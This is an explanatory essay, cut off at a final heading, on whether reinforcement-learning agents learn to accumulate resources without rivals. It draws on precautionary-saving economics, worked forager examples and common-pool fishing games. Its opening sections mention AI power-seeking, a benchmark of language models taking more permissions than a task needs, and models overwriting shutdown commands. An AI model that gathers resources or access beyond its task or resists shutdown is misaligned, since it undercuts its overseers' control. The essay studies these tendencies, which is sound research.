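# Do agents need rivals to learn to accumulate resources? Competitive, solitary and cooperative training compared

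## What is learned acquisitiveness, and what are the training conditions being compared?

Acquisitiveness is a learned tendency to gain and keep control of more resources than the current task or current consumption needs. AI safety researchers are interested in it because of instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever objective a model has, it can best meet that objective by gathering power and resources (*Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). This idea doesn't specify how the tendency would arise in training. An agent (a program that acts in some world and improves by trial and error) might learn to gather and hold resources because others could take what it leaves, or it might learn to do so even when alone because its own future is uncertain.

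### The field and the granary

Suppose a forager lives beside a field and owns a granary. The field is an open pool that anyone present can still take from, and the granary is a store of what the forager already holds. Each season the forager harvests, eats most of the grain, and has one sack left over.

The forager has eaten well, so the last sack is worth only 4 if it eats it now. Next season a sack will be worth 4 after a good harvest and 10 after a bad one. Rats and damp spare a stored sack nine times in ten, and the forager counts next season's meals at nine tenths of this season's. If every harvest is good, storing the sack is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, and eating it is better. If half the harvests fail, a sack next season is worth 7 on average, storing is worth 5.67, and the granary wins. No neighbour has appeared yet. (Economists reserve the term precautionary saving for saving that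 the uncertainty alone produces. In the example bad seasons also lower the average harvest, so both causes are at work.)

If a neighbour moves in and strips the field every year, the forager is certain to face a lean season and the stored sack is worth 8.1. If the neighbour instead leaves the field alone and raids the granary, so that a stored sack has only an even chance of surviving, storing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 7 = 3.15 and the forager does better to eat at once. A neighbour can therefore raise or lower the value of storing, depending on what it takes. The forager could also leave the grain standing in the field, which is as good as storing it if the grain will still be there next year. Either a neighbour or hail could remove that option.

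### Taking, holding, excluding and not sharing

Any measure of acquisitiveness needs a baseline for need. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark that puts language models in charge of a Linux machine, compares what the model takes with the minimum resources and permissions the task requires. This suits a task such as creating a user account that can read one folder, though even there the line was hard to draw. The language models that graded the transcripts flagged too much, and Azarm and colleagues had to revise the grading prompts. A forager that lives through many seasons has no such minimum, because its need depends on how bad the winters get. Present consumption is the safer baseline, though a surplus above it may be prudent.

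The baseline also has to account for what the agent already has. *Human Values Matter*, a 2026 study of communities of language-model agents, codes an attack as power-seeking if the attacker is already secure in resources, and as self-preservation if the attacker needs the proceeds to survive. Researchers need a log of holdings as well as actions to tell the two apart.

Experiments often merge four behaviours under one name. One of them is fast appropriation, which means taking resources quickly from an open pool. Its natural measures are how much an agent takes per step and how early it takes it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that harvests evenly throughout would average about 500, and one that harvests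 evenly but clears the ground by the halfway point would average about 250. Agents in that environment are rewarded as soon as they collect an "apple" and cannot store any, so a bare orchard is evidence only of fast appropriation.

An agent hoards when it keeps resources unused that it could consume, spend or share now. Measuring this requires an environment with an inventory, so that the experimenter can record how much the agent holds and for how long. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents facing a penalty for hunger carried an excess of the goods they could produce efficiently. Those goods were also stock for trade, so the excess alone does not show hoarding. Preventing trade and tracking the inventory would help distinguish the two. Agents can also learn to leave resources uncollected. In *A computational approach to visual ecology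 with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), simulated foragers that could sense their own satiety often paused in front of food when they were nearly full, apparently because anything above the cap would go to waste. They could not store food outside their bodies, and waiting helps only if the food stays where it is.

Exclusion is keeping others away from a resource, whether or not one uses it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a beam that could temporarily remove a rival from the game but earned no reward itself. Their measure is the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play. It includes shots that miss, and it would overlook a guard whose presence alone keeps others away. Perolat and colleagues also measure the variance of an agent's position and compare it with the agent's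 return. A small range with a high return suggests a defended territory.

Refusal to share is the hardest to observe because it requires an agent with a surplus, another in need, and an action for giving. The measure is how often the agent gives when all three are present. In a world without a giving action, the absence of gifts is not evidence of refusal.

An agent that trains alone has no one to exclude or refuse. A fair comparison of solitary and competitive training must therefore measure only taking and holding, or else test the solitary agent among others after training. Some evidence described as power-seeking doesn't bear on any of the four behaviours. As *Lessons from a Chimp* points out, experimenters often use proxies such as whether a model overwrites a shutdown command, but a model can do that without holding any resources.

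### Reward, return and the discount factor

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the return, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to reinforcement learning, defines it, is the rewards added up over time. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

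Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, so the choice of γ strongly affects how much an agent gains from storing food. At γ = 0.99, the default in the work of Perolat and colleagues, a meal fifty steps away counts for about 0.61 of a meal now. At γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.005. A forager trained with γ = 0.9 therefore gains almost nothing from storing grain it will eat in fifty steps, however bad the winter is and however many neighbours it has.

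The choice of reward also matters. If the forager is rewarded only for eating, any store it builds is a means to later meals. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) instead rewards agents for empowerment, roughly their control over what happens next, and they learn to gather resources and make tools. Accumulation is so close to this objective that we can learn little from the result about whether rivals are needed. In the same work, an agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting.

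With several learners, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which the next state of the world depends on all the agents' actions together. Each agent receives its own reward and usually sees only part of the world. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem when there is only one agent and it sees the full state. In principle, then, an experimenter can turn the solitary field into the contested one by changing the number of agents, although in practice much else changes too.

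### The training conditions

| Condition | Who or what else takes grain | What the agent's reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary, no shocks | Nothing; the field regrows by a fixed rule | Its own meals |
| Solitary, with shocks | Random hail, rats or failed harvests | Its own meals |
| Yoked control | Nobody, but grain vanishes with the timing and amounts recorded from a world with rivals | Its own meals |
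| Self-play | Current or past copies of the agent | Often victory over the copy, sometimes its own meals |
| Population-based training | Other members of the population, or nobody | Its own score, which also decides whose policy spreads |
| Independent learners, mixed motives | Other agents that learn at the same time | Its own meals, at partial odds with the others' |
| Team with a shared reward | Teammates | Everyone's meals together |

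Two of these names have more than one meaning. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes two uses of "self-play" in the literature. In the broad sense, all agents run the same learning algorithm, which would include most experiments with independent learners. In the narrow sense, which the table uses, an agent trains against its own policy. This requires symmetrical roles. A landowner and a landless raider, for example, could not easily share one policy because their actions and observations differ.

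The term "population-based training" has a similar but more troublesome ambiguity. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which many models train in parallel. The procedure periodically evaluates them, replaces poor performers with copies of better ones, and perturbs the copied settings before training continues. The models don't have to interact, and one of the paper's applications was machine translation. A hundred foragers could train this way on separate private farms. They would compete to be copied, but they would not be rivals in the sense that matters here, because none could take resources that another could have used. Albrecht and colleagues use the same name for an extension of self-play in which a policy trains against a distribution of other policies, including past versions of itself. If agents from such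 a population learned to hoard, the cause could be the encounters or the copying of top scorers, and finding out which would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

Self-play also tends to introduce a relative payoff, a score that depends on doing better than others. In a pure contest of this kind, burning a sack of grain is worthwhile if the neighbour loses more than the forager does. Independent learners with mixed motives have no such built-in incentive, because each gains from its own meals and benefits from a neighbour's hunger only if that frees up grain.

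A shared reward removes the conflict of interest between agents. A teammate can still empty the field, but every agent gets full reward for what that teammate eats. The difficulty is then working out whose actions earned the reward. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which two robots lift an apple while a third tries and fails. All three receive the reward, so training reinforces the third robot's useless attempt. Similarly, a forager could be rewarded for leaving a full granary untouched while its teammates feed everyone.

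### What a rival changes

A rival can change what a store is worth, what the agent stands to lose, and what the agent experiences while it learns. The granary example shows the first two. When the neighbour stripped the field, the value of a sack next season rose from 7 to 10. When the neighbour raided the granary, the chance of keeping a sack fell from 0.9 to 0.5. A worse climate could cause the first change and more rats could cause the second, so neither requires a neighbour. If only these two changes mattered, a solitary agent exposed to suitable shocks should learn to store as much as one with a rival.

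Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) make the case for experience as a separate influence in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine a solitary player on a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player has found it there is nothing more to learn. Several learners, by contrast, keep setting one another new problems, a sequence that Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) also argues that single-agent learning stops once the agent has mastered its task. The argument is strong for a fixed task but weaker for a variable one, because random weather keeps presenting the forager with new winters, even though the weather does not adapt to the forager's granary. Changing opponents do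 not always help agents learn either, since agents that keep adapting to one another's latest policy can end up repeating earlier strategies.

The yoked control separates these influences. It subjects a lone forager to a recorded sequence of losses caused by rivals, and nothing the forager does can provoke or prevent them. If it learns to store as much as the forager with live neighbours, the pattern of losses was enough to produce the storing. If it stores less, the difference comes from the neighbours' responses, for instance because guarding a store can deter a live raider but has no effect on recorded losses. The match is never exact. The record may include a loss of three sacks when the yoked forager holds only two, and a live raider would probably have chosen a fuller granary.

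### Optimal, learned and lasting

Training may not find storing even when storing is optimal. The textbook example of this problem is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both matched outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. But early in training the partner acts more or less at random, and against a random partner hunting the stag averages 2 and hunting hares averages 2.5. Albrecht and colleagues explain how this can push independent learners towards hares, after which each keeps hunting hares because the other does. Two foragers could learn to strip a field in the same way, even where mutual restraint would have been stable and better for both.

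Agents that train alone can also learn poorly. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021), a single agent harvests a stock that regrows, and an agent with a simplified, inaccurate picture of the stock can reach a better result, sooner, than one that sees it exactly. What an agent learns also depends on its experiences during training, and early hardship can have a lasting effect. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the traders soon learned to avoid the hunger penalty almost entirely, but their early encounters with it still significantly affected what they learned.

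Whether a behaviour lasts is a separate question. If a neighbour was always present in training, a forager that stores grain only when it sees a neighbour will have the same record as one that stores grain regardless. The test is to freeze the policy, remove the neighbour or make the harvests reliable, and see whether the forager still fills its granary. Leibo and colleagues came close to such a test when they matched policies trained in scarcity against policies trained in plenty at various levels of abundance, but they did this to estimate payoffs, not to see whether the aggression persisted. An experimenter can also resume training after the change and count the episodes until the forager stops storing grain it no longer needs.

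## Can an agent with no rivals learn to accumulate?

Economists have long studied solitary accumulation as a household's choice between consuming and saving. The household's income varies from period to period, and nobody else can take what it saves. The forager with the granary faces the same choice before any neighbour moves in. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) describes the problem in reinforcement-learning terms, with income as a state and consumption as an action. A trained agent that faces the same rewards and risks as the household therefore has the same best policy.

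### The saving problem

Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, sets out the problem for an agent that holds assets a, receives income y and cannot borrow. Each unit of assets becomes R units by the next period. R is above 1 for money that earns interest and below 1 for grain that rots. The agent has Ra + y to divide between consumption c and next period's assets a′, and the most it can expect from that position is

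V(a, y) = max over c of { u(c) + γ E[V(a′, y′)] }, with a′ = Ra + y − c and a′ ≥ 0.

Here u(c) is the reward from consuming c, γ is the discount factor (economists usually write β), and E is the average over next period's possible incomes. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next position, so that a lifetime of choices can be treated as one choice at a time.

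The best choice satisfies

u′(c) ≥ γR E[u′(c′)],

where u′(c), the marginal utility, is the gain from consuming slightly more when consumption is already c. The left side is what the agent gives up by storing a little more, and the right side is what it can expect to gain later. If the right side were larger, the agent should store more until the two were equal. If the left side is larger even when the agent stores nothing, it should consume everything it has.

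### What uncertainty adds

Suppose an agent lives for two periods and its reward in each is the logarithm of its consumption, c, so its marginal utility is 1/c. It receives an income of 10 in the first period, and there is no interest, spoilage or discounting. If it is certain to receive 10 in the second period too, it should consume 10 in each and save nothing.

Now let tomorrow's income be 5 or 15 with equal chance. The average is still 10. If the agent saves nothing, its expected marginal utility tomorrow is ½(1/5 + 1/15), or about 0.133, compared with 0.1 today, so it gains by saving. The best amount s satisfies

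1/(10 − s) = ½[1/(5 + s) + 1/(15 + s)],

which simplifies to 2s² + 20s − 25 = 0 and gives s ≈ 1.12. Since average income has not changed, all of this is precautionary saving. An agent that was certain to receive only 5 tomorrow would save 2.5, but it would be smoothing its consumption over a lean period it could foresee.

The precautionary amount grows with the spread of incomes:

| Tomorrow's income (equal chances) | Best saving today |
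|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 0 |
| 8 or 12 | 0.20 |
| 5 or 15 | 1.12 |
| 2 or 18 | 2.55 |
| 0 or 20 | 3.66 |

This happens because marginal utility, 1/c, falls steeply at first and then more gently as consumption rises. A fall in consumption from 10 to 5 raises marginal utility from 0.1 to 0.2, while a rise from 10 to 15 lowers it only to 0.067. Spreading out the possible incomes therefore raises the average marginal utility, and with it the value of a stored unit. The same holds for any reward whose marginal utility is convex in this way, a property economists call prudence.

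An agent can be risk-averse without being prudent. An agent with reward c − c²/40 dislikes risk over this range of incomes because each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. But its marginal utility, 1 − c/20, is a straight line, so an income of 5 or 15 gives the same average marginal utility as a certain income of 10. The agent therefore saves nothing in the two-period example.

Over a longer life, the ban on borrowing gives the agent another reason to save. Kuriksha (2021) explains in *An Economy of Neural Networks* that an agent with a nearly empty store cannot smooth its consumption, so it tries to avoid running that low. Insurance would weaken this motive. *Exponential utility with non-negative consumption* (2011) proves that, in its model, an agent consumes less now as its uninsurable income risk grows. A lone forager has nobody to insure it, so it may have more reason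 to store grain than one whose neighbours would feed it after a bad harvest.

A poor agent may save nothing despite the risk. In the example with incomes of 5 or 15, the agent saves only if it has more than 7.5 today, because below that level a unit eaten now is worth more than the 0.133 expected from saving it. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar wealth threshold for households with much longer lives. An experimenter who keeps a solitary agent close to starvation could see it save nothing and wrongly conclude that it would not accumulate if it had more.

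### Why the store stops growing

The same risk matters less to a rich agent. Suppose the agent in the example has 100 today instead of 10, and tomorrow's income is still 5 or 15. Without uncertainty, it would save 45 to smooth its consumption. Uncertainty adds only 0.23 to that, compared with 1.12 when the agent had 10. If it has 1,000 today, uncertainty adds about 0.02.

An impatient agent will at some point spend more than it adds. With rewards of the form c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), where a larger σ means a stronger aversion to risk, an agent that faces no uncertainty and can freely move consumption between periods multiplies it by (γR)^(1/σ) each period. At γ = 0.95, R = 1.02 and σ = 2, patience times return (γR) is 0.969, and consumption shrinks by about 1.6% a period. A rich agent behaves almost like this because income risk hardly matters to it, so it runs its wealth down. A poor agent has a strong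 precautionary motive and builds its wealth up when it can. Saving and spending balance at a level of wealth between the two, which economists call a buffer stock. Kaplowitz assumes γR < 1 so that a fully informed agent has no motive to accumulate beyond smoothing and precaution.

Impatience also affects how an agent responds to a windfall. *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions* (2026) identifies exactly which prudent reward functions guarantee that a given windfall raises an impatient agent's consumption more when the agent is poor than when it is rich. Without impatience, the guarantee fails even when there is no risk.

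Most reinforcement-learning worlds with an inventory satisfy the impatience condition because the discount factor is below 1 and stored wood or grain doesn't multiply, so R is at most 1. In the granary, γR is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best policy in such a world keeps a limited store, however uncertain the harvests are.

### When the motive disappears, and how a threshold restores it

If an agent earns one point for every unit it eats, its marginal utility is always 1. In the two-period example, every amount of saving then gives the same expected total of 20, and any discounting or rot makes it best to eat at once. An agent with curved utility also has no reason to store if its income is steady and γR is below 1. An agent without an inventory, as in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, cannot store anything, whatever its reward.

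A survival threshold can restore the motive to store food without changing the reward for eating. Suppose an agent earns one point per unit eaten, values a point tomorrow at 0.9 points today, has 10 units today and will receive either 5 or 15 tomorrow with equal probability. It stores nothing, because each stored unit gives up one point today for a return worth 0.9. Now suppose the agent starves if it eats less than 6 units on either day, and that surviving tomorrow brings later rewards worth 20 points. Storing one unit still loses 0.1 points, but it keeps the agent alive after a bad harvest, which adds 0.9 × ½ × 20 = 9 points. Storing a second unit would lose another 0.1 points without improving survival, so the agent stores exactly one. The risk of bankruptcy creates the same motive for an agent that must hold enough money to stay in business.

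Thresholds and curved utility do not always have the same effect. If tomorrow's income is 1 or 19, the agent needs to carry over 5 units to survive the bad case, but that leaves only 5 to eat today, and it would starve at once. Storing 4 would not be enough for the bad case, so the best it can do is store nothing and survive only if income is 19. The agent with logarithmic reward would save 3.09. An experimenter who relies on starvation to motivate storing therefore has to choose shortfalls that a store could cover.

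A penalty for running short can have a similar effect without ending the agent's life. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates an agent that manages a shop's inventory over ten periods. The agent earns 5 for each unit sold, pays 2 for each unit ordered and 1 for each unit left over, and loses 8 for each unit of demand it cannot meet. Demand averages 3 most of the time, but in a fifth of periods it averages 10. Under the exact solution, the agent orders 2.56 units on average across the possible stock levels. A neural network trained ten times from different random starts ordered 3.21 on average, and its return was 34.9 compared with the optimum of 40.4. The penalty justified some of the ordering, but the excess was a learning error that arose with no competitor in the market.

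### Do learners find the saving rule?

Rawat also tests a saver directly. The agent's income is a whole number from 1 to 5, with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35% respectively, so poor seasons are rare. Its reward has σ = 2, its savings earn a return of 1.02, and its discount factor is 0.95. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

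An agent in this world can increase its total reward by saving. With σ = 2, the reward for eating c units is −1/c, so an agent with 5 units that eats only 4 gives up 1/4 − 1/5 = 0.05 in reward now. The unit it saves adds at least 0.085 on average next season, or 0.081 after discounting, even before interest. Nearly a third of that gain comes from the one season in twenty when income is only 1.

Rawat evaluated the learned policy and the exact solution on the same ten random income sequences. Both had an average return of −4.941, and their consumption rules differed at most at one wealth level. The ten seeds were for evaluation, not separate training runs, so the result provides little evidence about how often training would succeed. But it shows that an agent without rivals can learn a nearly optimal saving rule by trial and error, at least in a world small enough for a table of values.

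In the same simulation, an agent learned to store more without either a rival or a worse climate during training. In this variant, each update gave low incomes more weight than their true probability, and the resulting policy consumed less at every level of wealth. Under the original incomes, its return was −4.948, almost as good as the ordinary learner's. When Rawat then made poor seasons much more common, the policy returned −8.486, compared with −8.692 for the ordinary learner. An agent given the new probabilities would have returned −7.606, so the extra caution closed only a small part of the gap.

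Rawat's survey includes a harder test with continuous choices. A lone household with logarithmic utility divides its output between consumption and capital, which produces more output later. Rawat trained two neural-network methods from scratch, ten times each. Proximal policy optimisation reached an average return of 45.82 and the other method reached 45.17, compared with 45.86 for the numerical solution. Productivity varied very little, so the household had reason to build up capital mainly because capital is productive. An agent can therefore learn this kind of accumulation without rivals or much risk.

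Earlier experiments had shown that learners could save, though under easier conditions. Hill, Bardoscia and Turrell (2021), in *Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single household over 20 periods. Its wage was 1 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, and it had to finish with no savings or debts. After about 25 rounds of training, each with 160 experiences, its consumption was within about 1% of the known solution. Hill and colleagues call this precautionary saving, but the household could foresee the wage cut exactly, so by the definition used here it learned to smooth its consumption. The method computed each action from the equations of the household's problem, which gave the learner much more help than Rawat's Q-learner had.

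In Shi's *Learning from zero* (2021), an agent had to learn to consume and save from reward signals alone, in an economy where productivity varied at random. Rawat reports that an agent of this kind eventually learns the optimal saving rule, and that exploring more speeds up learning but lowers the agent's welfare in the meantime. Kuriksha objects that Shi's agent needs hundreds of thousands or even millions of periods to learn, far more than a human lifetime. This is a serious objection to using it as a model of people, but it matters much less for an artificial agent, which can train for a million simulated periods.

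A high discount factor, which makes long-term storing worthwhile, may be a greater obstacle to learning it. Rawat describes a 2023 experiment by Atashbar and Shi in which a lone household usually learned a policy close to the benchmark, but some runs failed to converge when the discount factor was high.

### Learners that save too much or too little

In Kuriksha's own simulation, each agent faces random income shocks and sets its savings with a neural network that learns from a limited memory of past periods. When an agent remembers consuming a lot just before a period of hardship, the network's update raises its savings in similar situations. Kuriksha simulates many agents, but they are not rivals because their actions do not affect wages or interest rates.

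Many of these agents learned one of two bad policies. Some saved nothing and lived from one income to the next. Others saved as much as they could, and their wealth grew exponentially until Kuriksha capped it at roughly twice the highest wealth observed among fully rational agents. These agents saved too much, because the discount factor times the gross return on savings was about 0.99, and a product below 1 limits how much it is optimal to save.

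Unfamiliar situations contributed to the problem. Agents that inherited little wealth learned to manage small savings fairly well, but they had often not learned how to act once they became rich, and were more likely to end up saving too much. With better learning settings and memories that covered the whole range of situations, Kuriksha's agents came very close to the optimal policy. Rawat's more recent results also suggest that the traps are avoidable in simple worlds. Still, a solitary agent's enormous store could result from poor generalisation, and an experimenter would need the exact solution, or a good approximation, to find out.

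Past unemployment can also make a solitary agent save more. Kaplowitz simulates 50 agents for 50 quarters. Each alternates between employment, with an income of 1, and unemployment, with an income of about 0.47, and updates a neural network that estimates the value of its savings. Kaplowitz scores each agent's past unemployment every quarter from 0 (never unemployed) to 1 (always unemployed), giving recent quarters more weight. With current assets and income held constant, moving from 0 to 1 lowers consumption, and so raises saving, by 0.0378, or nearly 4% of an employed agent's quarterly income. Malmendier and Shen, who studied American households, estimated a much larger effect on consumption of −0.280, though their data covered two-year intervals.

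The effect comes from how the network generalises. When an agent loses its job, it is worse off than the network predicted, so the update lowers the estimated value of the amount it had saved. The update lowers the estimates for larger amounts by less, so the estimated benefit of having slightly more grows, and the agent saves more. At high levels of wealth, the effect can reverse.

An agent could also save more because it has come to expect unemployment more often. Kaplowitz separates the two explanations by the share of a windfall the agent spends. An agent whose value estimates have changed tends to spend a larger share, except when it has almost no assets, while an agent that solves the problem exactly but overestimates the risk of unemployment spends a smaller share. The same test could help an experimenter work out why a trained forager has stored food.

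However, these agents started with a good saving policy, because Kaplowitz first trained the network to match the fully rational solution. The simulation therefore shows only how experience changed that policy. Over the 50 quarters, the learners consumed more overall than the rational benchmark. Unemployment made some of them more cautious than others, but learning did not make the group as a whole save more.

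### When the target has no limit

Of these agents, only Kuriksha's extreme savers show open-ended accumulation, and they had not learned the optimal policy. The precautionary savers build buffers sized to the risks they face, then stop, even if they could easily save more. Accumulating without limit would be optimal only in a different kind of problem.

One way to get a solitary agent to accumulate is to raise patience times return, γR, to 1 or more. If γR is above 1 and there is no risk, the best policy makes consumption grow every period, and an agent with a steady income can sustain that only from a growing store. If γR is exactly 1, risk is enough to make the store grow. A prudent agent's expected consumption next period is then higher than its consumption now whenever next period is uncertain. Its store can't just fluctuate around a fixed level, because its average consumption would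 then stay level too. The two-period example had γR = 1, and saving stayed small there only because the agent's life was so short. Training episodes that end at a known time limit saving in the same way, since grain left over at the end earns no reward.

At γ = 0.99, a store only has to grow by slightly more than 1% a step to pass this point. Stored grain will not grow that fast, but livestock or money the agent can reinvest might. The return also has to stay high as the store grows. In Rawat's household economy, each additional unit of capital produces less than the one before, and without shocks the household stops accumulating at a capital stock of 4.29, where γR has fallen to 1. Losses to rats or thieves lower R, so accumulation stops at a smaller store.

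A reward for holding resources can also remove the limit on accumulation. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) shows that a stronger preference for wealth itself lowers the level of wealth at which an agent begins to save. A small constant reward per unit can make an agent save indefinitely. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility, a steady income of 10, a discount factor of 0.95 and a store that neither grows nor rots. It also earns 0.01 points each period for every unit it stored the period before. A unit held forever is then worth 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19. Once the agent consumes more than about 5.3 units per period, eating another unit is worth less than that, so it stores the remaining 4.7 or so every period for as long as it lives, with no uncertainty and no rivals. Experimenters who see this behaviour should check the agent's reward before looking for a social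 explanation.

A less obvious reason for a solitary agent to save is that its preferences may change. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) considers agents that may become less averse to risk in the next period. At a consumption of 100, marginal utility is 0.0001 for an agent with risk aversion σ = 2 but 0.01 for one with σ = 1, a hundred times higher. At a consumption of 10, the difference is only tenfold. The possible gain from keeping resources until preferences change therefore increases with wealth, while the ordinary precautionary motive fades. A solitary agent that is unsure what it will want later thus has a reason to save even when it is rich, though its store need not grow for ever, because it can spend the store once its preferences have changed. POWER, a measure of how useful a state is on average across many possible reward functions, includes a related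 uncertainty about goals.

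## When do rivals make storing pay more, and when less?

In the granary example, a neighbour made storing more worthwhile by stripping the field and less worthwhile by raiding the granary. The two-period saving problem shows how large these effects are when an agent can choose how much to save.

### A rival in the field

The agent with logarithmic reward has 10 units today, will receive 5 or 15 tomorrow with equal chance, and saves 1.12 when it is alone. Now a rival takes 2.5 units from tomorrow's harvest, whether it is good or bad, but cannot touch the store. The agent will receive 2.5 or 12.5, and its best saving s satisfies

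1/(10 − s) = ½[1/(2.5 + s) + 1/(12.5 + s)],

which simplifies to 2s² + 12.5s − 43.75 = 0 and gives s = 2.5.

Saving has more than doubled, mostly because the agent expects to be poorer. An agent certain to receive 7.5 tomorrow, the new average, would save 1.25 just to smooth its consumption. Lower average income therefore accounts for 1.25 of the 1.38 increase. The other 0.13 is extra precaution, since the same spread of incomes matters more to a poorer agent.

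The way the rival takes its grain also matters. In the last three rows below, it takes 2.5 units on average.

| What the rival takes from tomorrow's harvest | Agent's income tomorrow (equal chances) | Best saving today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 or 15 | 1.12 |
| A quarter of the harvest | 3.75 or 11.25 | 1.99 |
| 2.5 units | 2.5 or 12.5 | 2.50 |
| 5 units, half the time | 0, 5, 10 or 15 | 3.09 |

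A rival that takes a fixed share takes least when the harvest is bad, so the agent needs less protection, whereas one that comes unpredictably adds another risk. Agents in two experiments could therefore lose the same amount to rivals on average and still have quite different reasons to save.

### A rival in the granary

If the rival leaves the harvest alone but steals the whole store with probability p, a stored unit helps its owner only when the thief stays away. The condition becomes

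1/(10 − s) = (1 − p) × ½[1/(5 + s) + 1/(15 + s)].

The best amount to save falls from 1.12 with no theft to 0.70 when p is 10%, 0.24 when p is 20% and zero when p is 25%. The first unit saved would be worth 0.133 tomorrow if it were safe. When p is 25%, it is worth three quarters of that, or 0.1, which equals what the agent gives up by not eating it today.

A prudent agent responds to this danger by storing less because the thief takes everything, so a bigger store leaves the agent no better off after a theft. If the thief took exactly a tenth of the store every time, the agent would save 0.75, slightly more than the 0.70 it saves when it has a one in ten chance of losing everything. An owner can get much the same benefit by spreading its store over many hiding places.

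Theft does more damage after a bad harvest, and a thief whose own field has failed may be most likely to come then. If thefts happen only after bad harvests, the agent stops saving once it expects to lose its store in one bad year out of three, or one year in six overall. When thefts are unrelated to the harvest, it keeps saving until it expects to lose its store one year in four.

A single rival can also both take from the harvest and steal the store. If it takes 2.5 from the harvest, saving remains worthwhile until the chance of theft reaches 58%, because the agent needs its store more. When the chance of theft is about 35.5%, the agent saves 1.12, the same as it saves alone. An experimenter who compared only the sizes of the stores would conclude that the rival made no difference. To find the two effects, the experimenter would have to vary access to the field and access to the store separately.

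### Several users of one stock

In these examples the rival took its grain whatever the agent did. When several users harvest a stock that regrows, each one's restraint today affects how much the others can take tomorrow. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled this problem with international conflicts over fishing rights in mind. In their game, each user earns the logarithm of its own catch. If the users leave y fish in the water, the next season begins with

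x′ = y^α,

where the growth exponent α is between 0 and 1. The units are such that an unfished stock settles at 1. Each user chooses its catch according to the current stock, and takes account of what the others will do.

Suppose every user takes a fixed share of the stock each season. A stock 1% larger then raises a user's catch by 1% now and the next season's stock by α%. If A is the total value to the user of a proportional increase in the stock, A = 1 + αγA, where γ is the discount factor, so A = 1/(1 − αγ). A user choosing its catch c therefore tries to maximise

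log c + αγA log y, where y = x − c − (the others' catches).

One more fish in the net adds 1/c to this sum, and one fewer in the water subtracts αγA/y. Setting the two equal gives

y = c × αγ/(1 − αγ).

Each user is content when the stock left in the water is a fixed multiple of its own catch. If αγ is 0.9, the multiple is 9. A lone user therefore catches one fish for every nine it leaves. Two users each catch one for the same nine, leaving 9 out of 11, and ten users leave 9 out of 19. For n users, the share left standing is

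αγ / (n(1 − αγ) + αγ).

Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, give the matching formula for each user's catch.

| Users | Share left standing | Total share taken | Share taken by each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.053 |

The amount left in the pool is a better measure of acquisitiveness than the catch per agent in the last column, which could mislead an experimenter. Each of the ten competitors takes a smaller share than the lone user, so they look less acquisitive by that measure. But each would take only 1% if the ten managed the stock together as well as the lone user does.

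Small differences in the share of fish left uncaught each season add up over many seasons. With α = 0.95 and γ = 0.947, the stock settles at 13.5% of its unfished level with one user and at 2.2% with two. Each of the two users then catches less than a third of what it would get from an equal split of the lone user's catch.

Competition can even decide whether the stock survives. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, consider a stock that grows at a constant rate. With γ = 0.9 and growth of 15% a season, a lone user leaves 90% of the stock, which then grows by 3.5% a season. Two competing users leave about 82%, and the stock shrinks by about 6% a season until nothing is left. (Amir and Nannerup print the formulas for the two growth paths in each other's places, but the catches they derive give these figures.)

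Uncertain growth does not change the shares users take in Levhari and Mirman's game, because the two effects of risk on saving cancel exactly under logarithmic reward. Users who are more averse to risk than this leave more of the resource as precautionary saving when growth is uncertain, at least in the broader example that Antoniadou and colleagues solve. But they also prove that an extra user increases the total share taken in every game of the kind they study, where there is a single equilibrium and all users take the same fixed share.

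### A rival that responds

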